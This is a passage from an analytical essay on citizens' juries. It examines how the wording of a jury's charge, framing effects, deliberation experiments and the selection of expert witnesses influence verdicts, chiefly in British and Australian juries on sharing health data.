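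A narrower criticism is still valid, which is that some questions rule out answers many people would want to give. Organisers can check for this. Barisione suggests that they first consult parties, unions, experts and campaigners to identify the two or three main ways of seeing the issue, then involve people from each side in writing the briefing.

Barnes did something similar in Rockingham County, Virginia, where residents were fighting over gender identity, race and library books in schools. An advisory group from across the political spectrum agreed to ask how best to create "a safe and caring environment" for all students, within the law and with regard to the community's differing values. That question was hard to object to, which suited a process meant to get opponents talking, but it would make a poor charge for a jury because nobody could vote against it.

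### What goes into a charge

The Manchester organisers summarised their topic as "To what extent should patients control access to patient records for secondary use?" A juror can answer "not at all", but "to what extent" encourages jurors to choose a degree of control, and the question presupposes secondary use. The full charge was more open because the organisers also asked whether to allow the linked records at all. The words "if any" in the Australian charge on AI make refusal an ordinary answer. We can't tell from the wording alone whether jurors notice these differences.

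A presupposition is most damaging when it rules out an answer that people want to give. Pellizzoni (2018), in *Framing (De)politicization in Deliberative Arenas*, discusses a public debate in Genoa about a new urban motorway. The organisers' mandate covered only different versions of the project, but participants often disputed the need for any motorway and talked about railways and ordinary roads instead. Luigi Bobbio, whose account Pellizzoni is answering, points out that the discussion produced new ideas and real changes to the route that the authorities chose. Pellizzoni replies that the most important decision came before the debate began. The result alone does not show how many participants had wanted to drop the project.

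A charge may also describe the situation in a reassuring way. In Manchester, jurors had to assume that the NHS body would grant access only where it believed a request was lawful and "in a good cause". Some refused to take this on trust. Tully and colleagues report that one member of the second jury asked for proof that the public would benefit at all from having all the data in one place. Another juror came to suspect that the jury was there to legitimise the scheme. Jurors can evidently question the framing they are given, though one or two sceptics don't show that most people do.

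The examples in a charge matter because each one combines a user with a purpose. The Manchester jurors were far readier to give access to the drug company than to the insurer, but the drug company was studying an untreatable genetic disease, a very sympathetic purpose for a commercial user. Their answers are reasonable evidence of their views on those two requests, but much weaker evidence of their views on the two industries. If the drug company had been planning its marketing and the insurer had been studying how to prevent strokes, the jurors might well have favoured the insurer.

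Finally, all three "yes" answers in Manchester included a promise to publish the plans, because the organisers understood publication to be the legal minimum. Tully and colleagues conclude that patients should be told about such a scheme, but jurors who didn't mind whether patients were told could only have said so under "other", in fewer than 30 words. The conclusion is probably right, since jurors repeatedly raised transparency in discussion, but the vote adds little evidence for it.

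The list also placed the opt-out between publishing alone and an opt-in, where a juror looking for a compromise would naturally settle. It left out "dynamic consent", which lets patients change their permissions as often as they like. The jurors preferred an opt-out to the other options on the list, but they may not have preferred it to options left off the list.

### One question in two forms

The Manchester jurors saw the full list of answers twice, in questionnaires they completed alone at the start and end of the three days. While they were writing their report, the facilitators split the choice into three smaller questions, and the jurors voted privately on each. The table shows how many jurors chose each answer, with the first jury's figure before the second's. In the middle column, all 17 members of each jury voted on all three questions, so the same juror can be counted under more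 than one answer.

| Answer | Full list, at the start | Separate votes | Full list, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not create the records | 0, 0 | 0, 4 | 0, 0 |
| Publish the plans only | 2, 0 | 8, 5 | 2, 2 |
| Opt-out | 8, 12 | 16, 12 | 13, 10 |
| Opt-in | 6, 4 | 1, 5 | 1, 3 |
| Other | 1, 1 | not offered | 1, 2 |

Support for publishing alone rose from two of the 34 jurors to 13, then fell to four. The second jury cast four votes against creating the records, but nobody ticked "no" in either questionnaire.

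The closing figures differ slightly from those in Tully and colleagues' summary, which gives 24 votes for opt-out, six for opt-in and three for publishing alone. The table has 23, four and four, with three "other" answers. The summary also leaves one juror out of those in favour, so the researchers may have counted one of the written answers as a refusal. Reassigning the "other" answers could explain the summary's higher totals for opt-out and opt-in, but not its lower total for publishing alone. The differences are too small to affect the comparison.

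The form of the question could have produced the pattern without anyone changing their mind. Four jurors voted "no" in the separate vote, but it allowed only yes or no, so a juror who would accept the records with the right safeguards had no way to say so. On the full list, every "yes" came with at least one condition, and jurors could add more. Some used "other" to ask for a strong additional regulator or for children to get their own right to opt out at 16.

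The votes for publishing alone need a slightly longer explanation. The separate question was whether the NHS body should only publish its plans or should also give patients a choice, and it didn't specify what sort of choice. Suppose a juror rates an opt-out at 10, publishing alone at 8, and an opt-in at 0 because it would leave too many people out of the data. On the full list this juror picks the opt-out. In the separate vote, "a choice" might turn out to mean either system. If the juror thinks there is a probability *p* that it will mean an opt-in, then a vote for choice is worth

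10 × (1 − *p*),

which is less than 8 whenever *p* is above 0.2. So a juror who likes the opt-out best can still sensibly vote for publishing alone. The jurors' reasons fit this story. Those who favoured publishing alone wanted complete data and a cheap, simple process, and those who favoured an opt-out over an opt-in gave much the same reasons.

The other possible explanation is that jurors changed their minds. They voted on whether to allow the records on the second afternoon, after a day that included a privacy campaigner and an ethicist. They took the other two votes during the third day and completed the closing questionnaire at the end of it. Tully and colleagues say that jurors did change their minds between votes, and quote two members of the first jury who did. One had thought an announcement would be enough, because then everybody would be in the data, but came to feel that people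 had a right to decide. The other still saw the appeal of an announcement alone, but thought that few patients would opt out and that many would be angry if they had no choice.

Those two jurors account for some of the drop from eight to two, and there may have been others like them. But if changing opinions explain everything, support for publishing alone must have risen sharply and then fallen within three days, in both juries. That is possible, since the jurors first heard the case for complete data and then spent hours arguing about rights. The same rise and fall would also appear if the separate questions inflated the middle figure. Probably both happened, but the counts can't show how much each contributed because nobody gave the two forms to different jurors at the same time.

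Both juries wanted linked records with an opt-out, according to both the separate votes and the closing questionnaires, but the margins differed. The first jury voted for patient choice by only nine to eight. If one of the nine had voted the other way, its report would have recorded a majority against giving patients any choice, even though only two of its 17 members picked the no-choice policy from the full list a few hours later.

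### Wording experiments with people who answer alone

Survey researchers can randomly assign different wordings to large numbers of people, which jury organisers can rarely do. In *To share or not to share*, Yen, Dorussen and colleagues (2025) divided 2,335 people in England into four groups. Each group read about the NHS sharing either personal or anonymous records, described as either "data" or "information". People found sharing more acceptable when the word was "information". Anonymity did not make them more comfortable, and more than half objected to sharing records with drug companies for research or with local councils, whether or not the records were anonymous.

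Respondents therefore reacted to a change of word that made no practical difference, but showed no clear reaction to anonymity, a safeguard that makes a large difference. The reaction to the word may have been modest, because in a simple comparison between two halves of a sample this size, a gap of about five percentage points would pass the researchers' test of statistical significance. A smaller gap might not pass, so the survey could have missed a small benefit from anonymity.

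A much larger experiment found that framing had very little effect. Jones, Nelder and colleagues (2022), in *Public opinion on sharing data from health services*, surveyed 29,275 people in the UK. Before the main questions, each person saw one of three statements: a neutral one, one about the special sensitivity of mental health data, or one about the value of joining up physical and mental health care. The sensitivity statement made people slightly less willing to share mental health data for their own care, but had no detectable effect on their willingness to share physical health data. A rough calculation from the published statistics suggests that the choice of statement explained less than 0.1% of the variation in people's answers on mental health data.

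Jones and colleagues caution that they tested only true, unalarming statements, and that other researchers have found larger effects by emphasizing what people could lose. Reading a single mild sentence is also a much weaker treatment than working on a jury's charge for days.

Who would receive the data made far more difference. In the same survey, 89 per cent were likely to share de-identified physical health data with the NHS for research, and 21 per cent with companies that were not researching treatments. Opinion was about evenly split on sharing with companies that were researching treatments. Other surveys show gaps in the same direction. In *Public Awareness of and Attitudes Toward the Use of AI in Pathology*, 84 per cent of 1,518 people supported public bodies such as universities using de-identified health data to develop AI, and 57 per cent supported private research organisations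 doing so. A German telephone survey from June 2022, *Sharing health data for research purposes*, found 91 per cent willing to share anonymised data with German universities and 30 per cent with drug companies.

The same people rated each recipient, so these are not wording experiments, and seeing the recipients side by side may have made the ratings differ more. People also have good reason to answer differently about a company and a university. But whoever drafts a charge decides which recipients to name, and on these figures that decision matters much more than a sentence of mild reassurance or concern.

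Surveys of a single country can also disagree widely. *Health data sharing in Germany*, a survey from December 2023, found that only about 43 per cent were willing to share their data with public research institutions, less than half the figure for universities in a survey the year before. The earlier question specified anonymised data, and 17 per cent of the later respondents were undecided. The date, the sample and the description of the recipient also differed, so we cannot tell how much of the gap was due to wording.

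The parts of a proposal also affect one another. In *Public preferences for health data sharing governance*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) had 1,481 people in China make five choices each between data-sharing schemes whose features varied at random. The type of data had the largest effect, with general health information much more acceptable than sensitive kinds, and it also changed the effect of other features. Putting a neutral body with government links in charge made a scheme more attractive when the data were general and less attractive when they were sensitive, as did offering non-cash rewards. The Manchester charge mentioned "lots of detailed information" about patients' care without saying whether this included, for example, psychiatric notes, so jurors who pictured different records may in effect have been voting on different schemes.

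*Public Perceptions of Personal Data Spaces for Citizen-Centered Health Data Governance* (van Schyndel, van Noord and colleagues, 2026) found that willingness to share in Belgium varied much more with the recipient than with the purpose. The Manchester list allows one comparison between purposes and one between recipients, both before and after the jury. At the start, 17 of the 34 jurors would have given NHS clinicians and administrators access to decide which services to fund, and 29 would have given them access to research whether doctors prescribe appropriately. By the end, 32 supported each use. Support for university staff doing the same prescribing research rose from 23 to 29. After three days of evidence and discussion, the gap between the two purposes had closed, and the gap between the two institutions had halved from six votes to three.

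## Does discussion remove framing effects?

Survey respondents see only one version of a question, but jurors spend days with people who may see the issue differently. Many supporters of mini-publics expect this to undo most of a frame's influence. Experiments support this expectation when group members start out with different frames, but a jury's organisers give every juror the same charge.

### The argument that deliberation protects people

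In *Deliberative Democracy and Framing Effects* (2014), the political theorists Aubin Calvert and Mark Warren accept that framing is unavoidable, but argue that it is harmful when it leads people to decide before they have weighed the reasons. They think mini-publics can prevent this because organisers can bring together people who see the issue differently and give them time to compare competing frames.

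John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer hope deliberation will produce "meta-consensus", an agreement about which considerations and options deserve to be taken seriously. They don't expect it to make people agree on a policy. With meta-consensus, a politician would find it harder to win by hiding one consideration. Niemeyer's main example is an Australian citizens' jury on a road through the Daintree rainforest. Political campaigning had made the road a symbol, and in Niemeyer's account the symbolic arguments lost their influence as jurors examined them.

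It is less clear that talking to each other helped those jurors. Minozzi, Kennedy and colleagues point out in *Testing the Benefits of Public Deliberation* that Niemeyer's earlier study with Robert Goodin had no control group and found that attitudes changed most before the deliberation itself. If so, jurors changed their minds mostly while taking in the information the organisers gave them.

### Why the mix of frames matters

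James Druckman and Kjersten Nelson ran the best-known experiment on whether discussion removes framing effects, reported in *Framing and Deliberation* (2003). Participants read an article about campaign finance reform (limits on political donations). One version framed reform as an issue of free speech, and the other as an issue of special interests' influence. Some participants then gave their opinions without discussing the article. Others discussed it first, either in groups where everyone had read the same version or in groups that mixed the two.

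Among people who did not talk, the version they had read affected their opinions. Discussion with others who had read the same version did not change this effect, but discussion among people who had read different versions eliminated it. Where the effect did occur, it had disappeared when the researchers asked again ten days later.

The example of the hospital that wants to share records shows why the mix could matter so much. Suppose people who read about cancer research remember three benefits and one risk, while people who read about re-identification remember one benefit and three risks. If two of each meet and pool what they remember, all four judge the plan from the same list of eight benefits and eight risks. If four people who read about cancer research meet, their list has 12 benefits and four risks, the same three-to-one ratio that each of them started with.

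In *Political Preference Formation*, Druckman (2004) found a similar pattern for equivalence framing, using problems like the one about saving 600 people from a disease. Discussion in groups whose members had seen different wordings greatly reduced the framing effect, and often removed it. Giving people who worked alone a second description of the same options in the opposite terms had the same result. Discussion reduced the effect less reliably in groups whose members had all seen the same wording.

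A second description worked without any conversation, which suggests that people mainly need to encounter the other frame, and that talking is one of several ways to do so. *Deliberation and Framing* (2018), a chapter in *The Oxford Handbook of Deliberative Democracy*, similarly argues that ordinary political competition can provide many of the advantages of deliberation, as long as people think carefully about the rival frames.

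Both of Druckman's experiments used short discussions without witnesses, so a jury might do better at removing framing effects. But the researchers also wrote both frames and made sure that every mixed group included people who had seen each one, whereas a jury isn't guaranteed to hear both.

### When the whole group hears one frame

*Framing Public Discussion of Gay Civil Unions* (Price, Nir and Cappella, 2005) came closer to a jury's situation, because everyone in a group heard the same frame from the moderator. In the days before the 2000 presidential election, 235 Americans in 50 online groups discussed the legal recognition of same-sex couples. Seventeen groups were conservative, 15 were liberal and 18 mixed people from across the political spectrum.

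In 24 randomly chosen groups, the moderator asked about "civil unions for gay couples" and, about five minutes later, whether this was a matter of equal rights. In the other 26, the moderator asked about "marriage for homosexuals" and then about special rights. Both openings gave a reason for and one against. The discussions lasted 10 or 11 minutes, and the researchers counted the favourable and unfavourable statements and the arguments on each side.

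The researchers expected more opposition under the "marriage" wording, but found no significant overall difference between the two wordings. The effect of the wording depended on the group's politics. All figures in the table are averages per group, and net tone is the number of favourable statements minus the number of unfavourable ones.

| Type of group | Supporting arguments, "civil unions" | Supporting arguments, "marriage" | Net tone, "civil unions" | Net tone, "marriage" |
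|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 3.0 | 1.0 | −6.8 | −7.9 |
| Mixed | 2.3 | 2.8 | −7.3 | −2.1 |
| Liberal | 2.4 | 4.4 | −0.4 | +1.3 |

Conservative and liberal groups produced similar numbers of supporting arguments when the wording was "civil unions", but liberal groups produced more than four times as many as conservative groups when it was "marriage". An average over all the groups would hide this because the wording had opposite effects on the two sides.

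The mixed groups, which most resemble a jury, had a net tone about five statements more hostile under "civil unions" than under "marriage", a larger gap than in either type of like-minded group. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that chance would produce a gap this big about 6 per cent of the time. Only nine mixed groups heard each wording, and any of the three types of group could have shown a large gap by chance, so this is weak evidence that the wording affected the mixed groups, but it is also a poor basis for claiming that a mix of political views protected them.

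The experiment did show that people bring their own frames to a discussion. One mixed group that heard only about civil unions turned almost at once to marriage and the Bible. A member of a liberal group, asked about equal rights, objected to the label "special rights", which the moderator had not used. Price and colleagues also found signs that people had more to say when the question used their opponents' frame. Conservative groups averaged about 22 statements under "civil unions" and 16 under "marriage", while liberal groups averaged 11 and 16.

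The study measured what people said and did not ask each group for a verdict. The two wordings also described different policies, because a civil union was a weaker legal status than marriage. Some of the difference in what people said may have been a reasonable response to that. The controversy was also familiar, and both presidential candidates had addressed it in the debates. Participants already knew the rival frames, but people deciding about linked GP and hospital records may not.

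### Better talk and different conclusions

Public Agenda, an American organisation that promotes public engagement, used eight focus groups to compare two ways of presenting reform of Social Security, the US public pension system. The Communication Initiative's *Beyond Debate* summarises the results. Four groups received two opposing arguments in the style of a media debate. The other four received a short non-partisan introduction and three approaches to the problem, each with its trade-offs. The moderators did not know what the researchers were testing.

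The groups with three approaches asked more about how Social Security worked and where its problems came from. They were more realistic about hard choices and suggested more solutions. People in the debate groups spoke more in generalities about personal responsibility and big government, complained more about greed and corruption, and often drifted off the subject or repeated themselves.

This is useful to anyone writing a jury's briefing, although eight groups is a very small sample and the two sets of materials differed in several ways. The extra background might have improved the discussion even if the number of approaches had stayed at two. The researchers compared the quality of discussion, so we can't tell from the results whether the two sets of groups would have recommended different pension policies.

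A better discussion could still depend on how the issue is framed. If all three approaches to sharing health data assumed that companies would have access, a two-sided debate about whether they should might lead to a worse conversation but a more informative vote.

In a follow-up study, *Framing for Democracy*, Kadlec, Sprain and Carcasson (2012) gave an issue framed as a conflict to students with different amounts of practice in deliberation. The students with training were better able to reframe it as a problem to work on together. Most jurors arrive without such training, so a facilitator would probably have to help them do the same. As in the earlier study, the outcome was the kind of discussion that followed, not the policy people chose.

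### Experiments inside real deliberative events

Few researchers have been able to randomise parts of an actual mini-public. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* cites two experiments that separate the effects of a deliberative poll's parts, one by Sandefur and colleagues (2022) and an earlier one in New Haven, Connecticut, described in *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, 2010).

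In March 2002, 133 residents of New Haven and the surrounding towns spent a weekend discussing two local issues. One was whether to expand the airport's passenger service, keep it as it was or end it. The other was whether towns should share the property taxes they collected from new businesses, and if so, whether sharing should be voluntary, encouraged by state incentives or compulsory. The organisers randomly divided people into 16 small groups. Eight groups discussed the airport first, and the other eight started with tax sharing. Everyone answered the same questions before the event, after the first session and at the end.

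The survey after the first session was the most revealing, because everyone had received the briefing materials by then but each half had discussed only one issue. J-PAL's *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States* reports that views on tax sharing had changed dramatically among people who had discussed it and not at all among those who had discussed the airport. Discussing the airport had a much smaller effect on views about the airport.

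Familiarity probably explains the difference. The main local newspaper had published 74 articles on the airport in the previous year, and only seven of its articles mentioned tax sharing. Earlier deliberative polls fit this explanation. Across seven of them, Farrar and colleagues report a correlation of −0.61 between how much participants knew beforehand and how far average opinion moved. Seven polls is a small sample, but the relationship is plausible. Most people know little about how health services use data, so a jury on the subject is likely to be closer to the tax-sharing case, where nearly all the change happened in sessions the organisers had designed.

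The order of the topics did not change which option won. On the airport, expansion would have beaten each alternative in a head-to-head vote throughout. On tax sharing, the option that would have done so changed from state incentives to voluntary agreement in both halves of the sample, each time during the period when that half discussed it. This is some of the best evidence that a deliberative result can survive a random change in the process. But topic order is a mild test, since both halves used the same briefing materials and chose from the same options.

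The New Haven researchers also tested an idea close to Dryzek and Niemeyer's meta-consensus. Suppose jurors rank three policies, and majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Then no policy beats both of the others, and whoever picks the pair for the final vote can decide the result. This cannot happen if everyone's preferences are *single-peaked*, meaning the options can be placed along one line so that each person likes an option less the further it lies from their favourite in either direction.

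For health data, the line might run from publishing the plans, through an opt-out, to an opt-in. A juror who likes the opt-out best fits this order whichever option comes second. A juror who prefers publication, then an opt-in, then an opt-out does not. The researchers measure how close a group comes to the ideal as

*S* = *m* / *n*,

where *n* is the number of people in the group and *m* is the largest number whose rankings fit a single line. If four jurors out of five fit, *S* is 0.8.

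Discussion in New Haven brought preferences closer to this pattern, especially on tax sharing. Across 13 issues in deliberative polls, *S* rose by about 0.1 on average. Deliberation may therefore make a verdict depend less on how organisers divide the question into separate votes, which was a concern in Manchester.

However, one possible explanation Farrar and colleagues give for the change is that participants simply learn the order that political elites already use. In that case, people agree on how to order the options because they have absorbed someone else's frame. A briefing that lists data policies from the least patient control to the most gives jurors such an order, so a rise in *S* can't show whether they worked it out for themselves.

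Other randomised studies have compared ways of deliberating. Gastil (2018), in *The Lessons and Limitations of Experiments in Democratic Deliberation*, describes a trial by Carman and colleagues on the use of evidence in medical care. In the trial, 961 people deliberated in 76 groups, in formats ranging from a two-hour meeting to a three-day citizens' panel with seven experts, and another 377 people received only the reading materials. The share of factual questions answered correctly rose by 8 per cent among the readers and 17 per cent in the citizens' panels. Average attitudes moved on two of three questions, and only the panels produced a significant change on both. Gastil calls the differences slight, which mildly eases the worry that a verdict depends on the format. However, the trial did not vary the framing.

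In 2017, Minozzi and colleagues recruited several hundred constituents of two US senators to compare group discussion with solitary thought about immigration reform. Some talked online in groups, and others worked alone through a questionnaire that asked them to confront the same trade-offs. A control group could look at the same information or skip it. Across measures such as knowledge, satisfaction and whether people felt they had changed their minds, discussion had almost twice the overall benefit of thinking alone. All three groups had access to the same videos, so any slant in the videos would have been common to all of them.

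### Frames from outside and frames from the organisers

These experiments give good reason to think that a jury can weaken frames that reach its members from outside. One juror may have read a leaflet about the benefits of medical research, and another may remember news reports about companies buying patient data. They are much like the members of Druckman and Nelson's mixed groups, and they also hear witnesses who disagree. If outside frames fade within days anyway, as they did in that experiment, a jury lasting several days has a further advantage.

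Every juror gets the organisers' frame from the charge and the briefing. In this respect a jury is like the groups whose members had all read the same article, where discussion gave little or no protection against framing. The frame's effect also has no time to fade, because the jurors work with the frame until they vote.

Recruiting people with different prior views helps less than it may seem, because supporters and opponents of data sharing can both see the issue as a choice between medical research and privacy. A counterframe, in Barisione's sense, requires someone to raise a consideration the original frame leaves out, such as whether patients should share in any profits. Whether anyone does so depends partly on how common that thought is among the public.

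If a proportion *p* of the public would raise it without prompting, and jurors are a random draw, the chance that at least one of 18 jurors does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)^18.

The chance is about 85 per cent when *p* is 10 per cent, 60 per cent when *p* is 5 per cent, and 17 per cent when *p* is 1 per cent. On a subject as widely debated as same-sex marriage in 2000, even a group of five would usually contain somebody who knew the rival frame. For the secondary use of health records, many considerations may be closer to the 1 per cent case. Even if somebody thinks of the point, the others still have to take it seriously.

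At 5 per cent, the consideration would come up in only one of the two juries in nearly half of all pairs of repeat juries. This could be one reason juries with the same design sometimes reach different verdicts. At 1 per cent, both juries would usually miss it, and their agreement would seem to confirm the verdict.

Nobody appears to have tested this directly by giving randomly chosen citizens' juries different charges on the same policy. The question will matter more if mini-publics gain more authority. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) proposes "consent assemblies", randomly selected panels that would agree or refuse to let companies process data on behalf of everyone affected, including data for training AI models. Members would hear from different stakeholders and could set conditions. That should expose many of the frames companies and campaigners use. But somebody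 would still have to write the request for consent, and the assembly's answer would bind people who never attended.

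## How the choice of expert witnesses affects the verdict

If only one person in a hundred would think of a consideration unprompted, a jury of 18 will usually miss it unless a witness raises it. So when organisers choose witnesses, they also decide part of what jurors can consider. Five British and Australian projects asked juries about uses of health data between 2016 and 2023. None deliberately varied its witnesses, so none measured how much the choice affects verdicts, but they recorded who spoke, how jurors' opinions changed and whether jurors found the evidence fair.

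### Finding people willing to speak

Usually the organisers or their advisers draw up a list of experts and invite them. Roberts, Lightbody and colleagues (2020), in *Experts and evidence in deliberation*, studied this process in three juries on wind farms, held in Scottish towns in 2013 and 2014. They interviewed all seven witnesses and compared the juries with nine other projects on energy and the environment. A board of advisers suggested names, and the organisers approached 25 people to fill seven places. Most of those who declined had no time. One witness came from the advisory board because the organisers could find nobody else. None of the seven were women, although the organisers had invited several. The organisers of a Canadian project on electricity approached 34 people to fill the same number of places.

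None of these projects paid witnesses for their time. People whose job or cause is connected to the subject have the most reason to give up a Saturday unpaid, which may be why organisers find neutral witnesses hard to recruit. A line-up may partly reflect who was free and who cared enough to come, even if it looks like a considered sample of expert opinion.

Roberts and colleagues consider it best for jurors to name their own witnesses and worst for the sponsor to recommend them. In the data juries, the organisers chose the witnesses, whereas a jury of 50 in South Australia came close to the ideal in 2016. It was examining an official inquiry into the nuclear industry and picked witnesses from a list of 85 people who had made submissions. A follow-up jury of 350 chose from 200 candidates, including 40 the jurors had added. But jurors who are new to a subject may not know whom they need to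 hear, and may choose speakers who already agree with them.

### What each kind of witness does

In 2016 the Manchester organisers asked impartial witnesses to keep to matters of fact in their talks and when answering questions. Partial witnesses could also appeal to values. The organisers explained the difference to the jurors.

A balancing witness can also help when an expert's neutral explanation sounds like an argument for one side. *Should free-text data in electronic medical records be shared for research?* (Ford, Oswald and colleagues, 2020) describes a three-day jury near Brighton that asked 18 people about the notes and letters doctors write in ordinary words. These contain details that the standard codes in a record leave out, but it is harder to remove everything that could identify a patient. A computer scientist who is only explaining how software removes names can still seem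 to be making a case for using the notes. The organisers therefore had a barrister with medical training, who also gave the talk on the law, put challenging questions to two of the experts.

The Australian juries had no advocates. *Placing conditions on sharing general practice data for research*, by Braunack-Mayer, Green and colleagues, describes two juries of 20 people, in Sydney and Melbourne, that considered whether researchers should use GP records. The table compares their speakers with those of the British juries.

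| | Manchester, 2016 | Manchester and York, 2017 | Brighton, free text | Sydney and Melbourne, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and law | GP; data protection official | Engagement director of the sponsoring programme; GP; law lecturer | Clinician; computer scientist; health researcher; bioethicist; barrister | Talks on GP records, data linkage, ethics, law, and public and patient views |
| Case for wider use | University data researcher | Director of the sponsoring programme; its data governance consultant; consultancy executive | Researcher | Nobody assigned |
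| Case for caution | Privacy campaigner | Technology journalist | Medical confidentiality campaigner | Nobody assigned |
| Arguments both ways | Ethicist | Ethicist | Nobody assigned | Nobody assigned |
| Questions on the jury's behalf | Nobody assigned | Doctor and barrister; the same journalist | The same barrister | Nobody assigned |

Three of the 2017 witnesses worked for Connected Health Cities, the programme whose projects the jurors were judging. One of them, its director of public engagement, appeared as an impartial witness. The jurors needed someone to describe the programme, and an insider knew it best. But they had been told that impartial witnesses stick to facts, so they had less reason to question this description than one from an advocate.

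The journalist, Alexander Martin of the technology news site *The Register*, was there to warn of the risks of commercial use and to cross-examine the consultancy executive about it. Tully and colleagues' published timetable for 2017 lists the cross-examinations but no separate talk by Martin, whereas the privacy campaigner in 2016 had a full session. A talk gives a witness more room to present an opposing framing, because a good questioner can expose a weak claim but mostly has to work with the topics the other witness has raised.

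In Australia, seven of the eight people who gave evidence had also co-written the study. Two of them came from a patients' organisation and spoke about the public's concerns, so jurors did hear about the risks, but nobody had the job of arguing that researchers should not have the data.

### Which way opinions moved

In most of these juries, more people moved towards sharing data than away from it. Tully and colleagues report that 17 of the 2016 jurors became more willing to share and two moved towards more patient control. The shift is less one-sided in their table of answers to the main question, where 12 of the 19 jurors who changed their answer chose an option with less patient control than before, four chose one with more, and three moved to or from "other".

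The shift is clearer on the question of who should have access. Each of the 34 jurors said yes or no to seven possible users, and the number of yeses rose from 99 to 151 out of 238 answers. Jurors changed from no to yes 64 times and from yes to no 12 times.

The organisers of the 2017 and Brighton juries asked jurors how willing they would be to let medical researchers use their own records without names or addresses. In 2017, 16 of the 36 jurors became more willing and five less. In Brighton, seven became more willing and five less. If those 12 Brighton jurors had each been equally likely to become more or less willing, a split at least that uneven would occur about three times in four, so the Brighton result is weak evidence of any general shift.

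Everyone who became less willing in these two projects moved from "very willing" to "fairly willing". Half of the Brighton jury, nine people, had started at "very willing" and could only stay there or go down. Some of the movement may be ordinary variation in survey answers, which would have appeared even if nobody had heard a witness.

The largest changes came in Australia, where 39 jurors completed both surveys. The number willing to share GP data with university researchers rose from 12 to 35, and with researchers in private industry from 5 to 18. The absence of an opposing advocate may have contributed, but comparing the Australian and British jurors can't show whether it did, because the Australians started from a much lower level of support and answered different questions.

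### Learning or persuasion

Jurors have *learned* if they change their minds because of a relevant fact that any competent witness would have given them. They have been *persuaded*, in the sense that worries critics of juries, if the change depended on how well their particular witness spoke or which true facts that witness chose to mention. Jurors often learn and are persuaded at the same time.

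In the 2017 juries, for example, 21 jurors said they had changed their minds about commercial use, and those who explained why had become more favourable. A common reason was feeling better informed, especially about safeguards. The programme's own consultant gave the talk on how it would protect patient data. Nothing suggests that the talk was inaccurate, and the jurors may well have learned from it. But a specialist in data breaches could have given an equally accurate talk about safeguards that failed, and some of the same jurors might have become more cautious.

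Other results do suggest that jurors were thinking for themselves. The 2017 jurors became less keen on the frailty project, and their support for forecasting demand on emergency departments fell from 26 to 23, even though the programme's director had explained why the projects mattered. The Australian jurors became far more willing to share data with researchers but slightly less willing to let anyone link it to education, social service or criminal justice records. If the jurors had simply absorbed a message in favour of sharing, their views would probably have shifted the same way on every question.

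However, only half of the Australian jurors felt they understood how researchers link datasets, even after a programme that included a talk on the subject. The jurors' support for university research still nearly tripled. This may be reasonable, since people often rely on experts they trust without following the details, but it makes the choice of experts more important.

A before-and-after survey measures the combined effect of the facts, the speakers, the discussion among jurors and the ordinary variation in people's answers. These effects can't be separated with only one set of witnesses, and repeating the jury doesn't help because the second group hears the same witnesses. Tully and colleagues conclude from the 2016 juries that members of the public, once informed of the risks and benefits, believe privacy should not prevent research that can help patients. The evidence supports this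 conclusion for people informed by those five witnesses. Extending it to informed people in general assumes that another reasonable choice of witnesses would have had much the same effect.

### What jurors notice

Most jurors thought the evidence was fair. In the 2021 juries on pandemic data, 48 of 53 jurors thought the balance was fair. In Brighton, 15 of 18 did, and the other three thought the information leaned towards using the data. In 2017, 31 of 36 said the impartial witnesses had never tried to influence them.

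Jurors complained mostly about what happened during the sessions. One juror in 2016 interpreted the uneven quality of the talks as deliberate manipulation. Another thought the experts' roles made them "naturally inclined to imply certain things", though nobody had openly tried to persuade the jury. Some jurors in 2017 found the cross-examination rehearsed, and one objected that the commercial examples came late in the programme, when most people were too tired to question them properly. The wind-farm jurors found their "neutral" witness helpful but doubted that the witness was neutral.

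Ford and colleagues concede that their impartial experts were probably inclined to favour the use of medical notes, because they worked in that field. Organisers would probably struggle to avoid this entirely, because the people who know most about extracting information from medical notes have generally chosen to do it for a living.

Jurors can spot a slanted talk when another witness contradicts it, the speaker dodges a question, or the tone seems wrong. They have no such clues when a witness is missing. The Brighton organisers had decided not to cover commercial use of the notes or their linkage with other records, both of which could matter a great deal to a patient. Fifteen jurors still called the information balanced. They were answering honestly, because the question was about the balance between using data and protecting it, and the programme did present both sides of that issue.

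The Australian organisers more usefully asked jurors whether the evidence had left out important issues. Most jurors said they had heard opposing views, but 32 per cent thought important issues were missing. One wanted to know about the best studies to come out of data sharing and the largest breaches. People can evidently sense a gap in the evidence when asked, but they are less likely to identify a consideration that has never occurred to them.

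The lack of a witness on a relevant subject can also count against a proposal. No witness in 2017 was assigned to explain how the NHS would pay for or deliver the services that the planned projects were meant to improve, so jurors relied on what they had heard in the media about closures and shortages. One juror couldn't see how anyone could plan for demand on emergency departments, since these exist to deal with the unexpected. Someone who ran such a department might have cleared this up quickly. Tully and colleagues suggest keeping an independent expert on hand throughout, but note that earlier juries had mixed results with this and that the expert can become another source of bias.

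### What oversight panels check

An oversight panel is meant to catch problems that the jurors can't. In 2016 the panel reviewed the choice of witnesses as well as the materials. A pilot day with seven members of the public, at which two of the witnesses gave their talks, also led to changes. In Brighton the panel reviewed the slides of all seven witnesses, including the two advocates, and asked for changes to several.

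For 2016 and 2017, Tully and colleagues mention checks only on the impartial witnesses' talks. A panel could also check advocates' talks for accuracy, although checking them for balance would make little sense because they are supposed to be one-sided. In the wind-farm juries, some witnesses made claims they couldn't support, and three of the seven later said the organisers should have screened the evidence. The organisers had asked for slides in advance, but nobody sent any.

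Panel members and witnesses also tend to come from the same few organisations. In 2016 the data protection regulator supplied both an impartial witness and a panel member. Another panel member chaired the Confidentiality Advisory Group, a national body concerned with access to patient information, and in 2017 the group's chair was an impartial witness. The director of public engagement at Connected Health Cities was also an impartial witness in 2017, and the holder of that post sat on the Brighton panel. The ethicist and the university data researcher from 2016 both returned in 2017, when the researcher was director of the sponsoring programme.

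None of this implies bad faith, since few people know the field well and a panel of outsiders might miss technical errors. But specialists in data governance are more likely to notice a missing point about the law than a missing witness, such as a patient whose records had been misused or one whose treatment had depended on research. None of the British line-ups included a witness chosen to speak from experience as a patient. Witnesses speaking from personal experience were also rare in the environmental projects, although at least half of the wind-farm experts thought that hearing from ordinary people would have strengthened the evidence.

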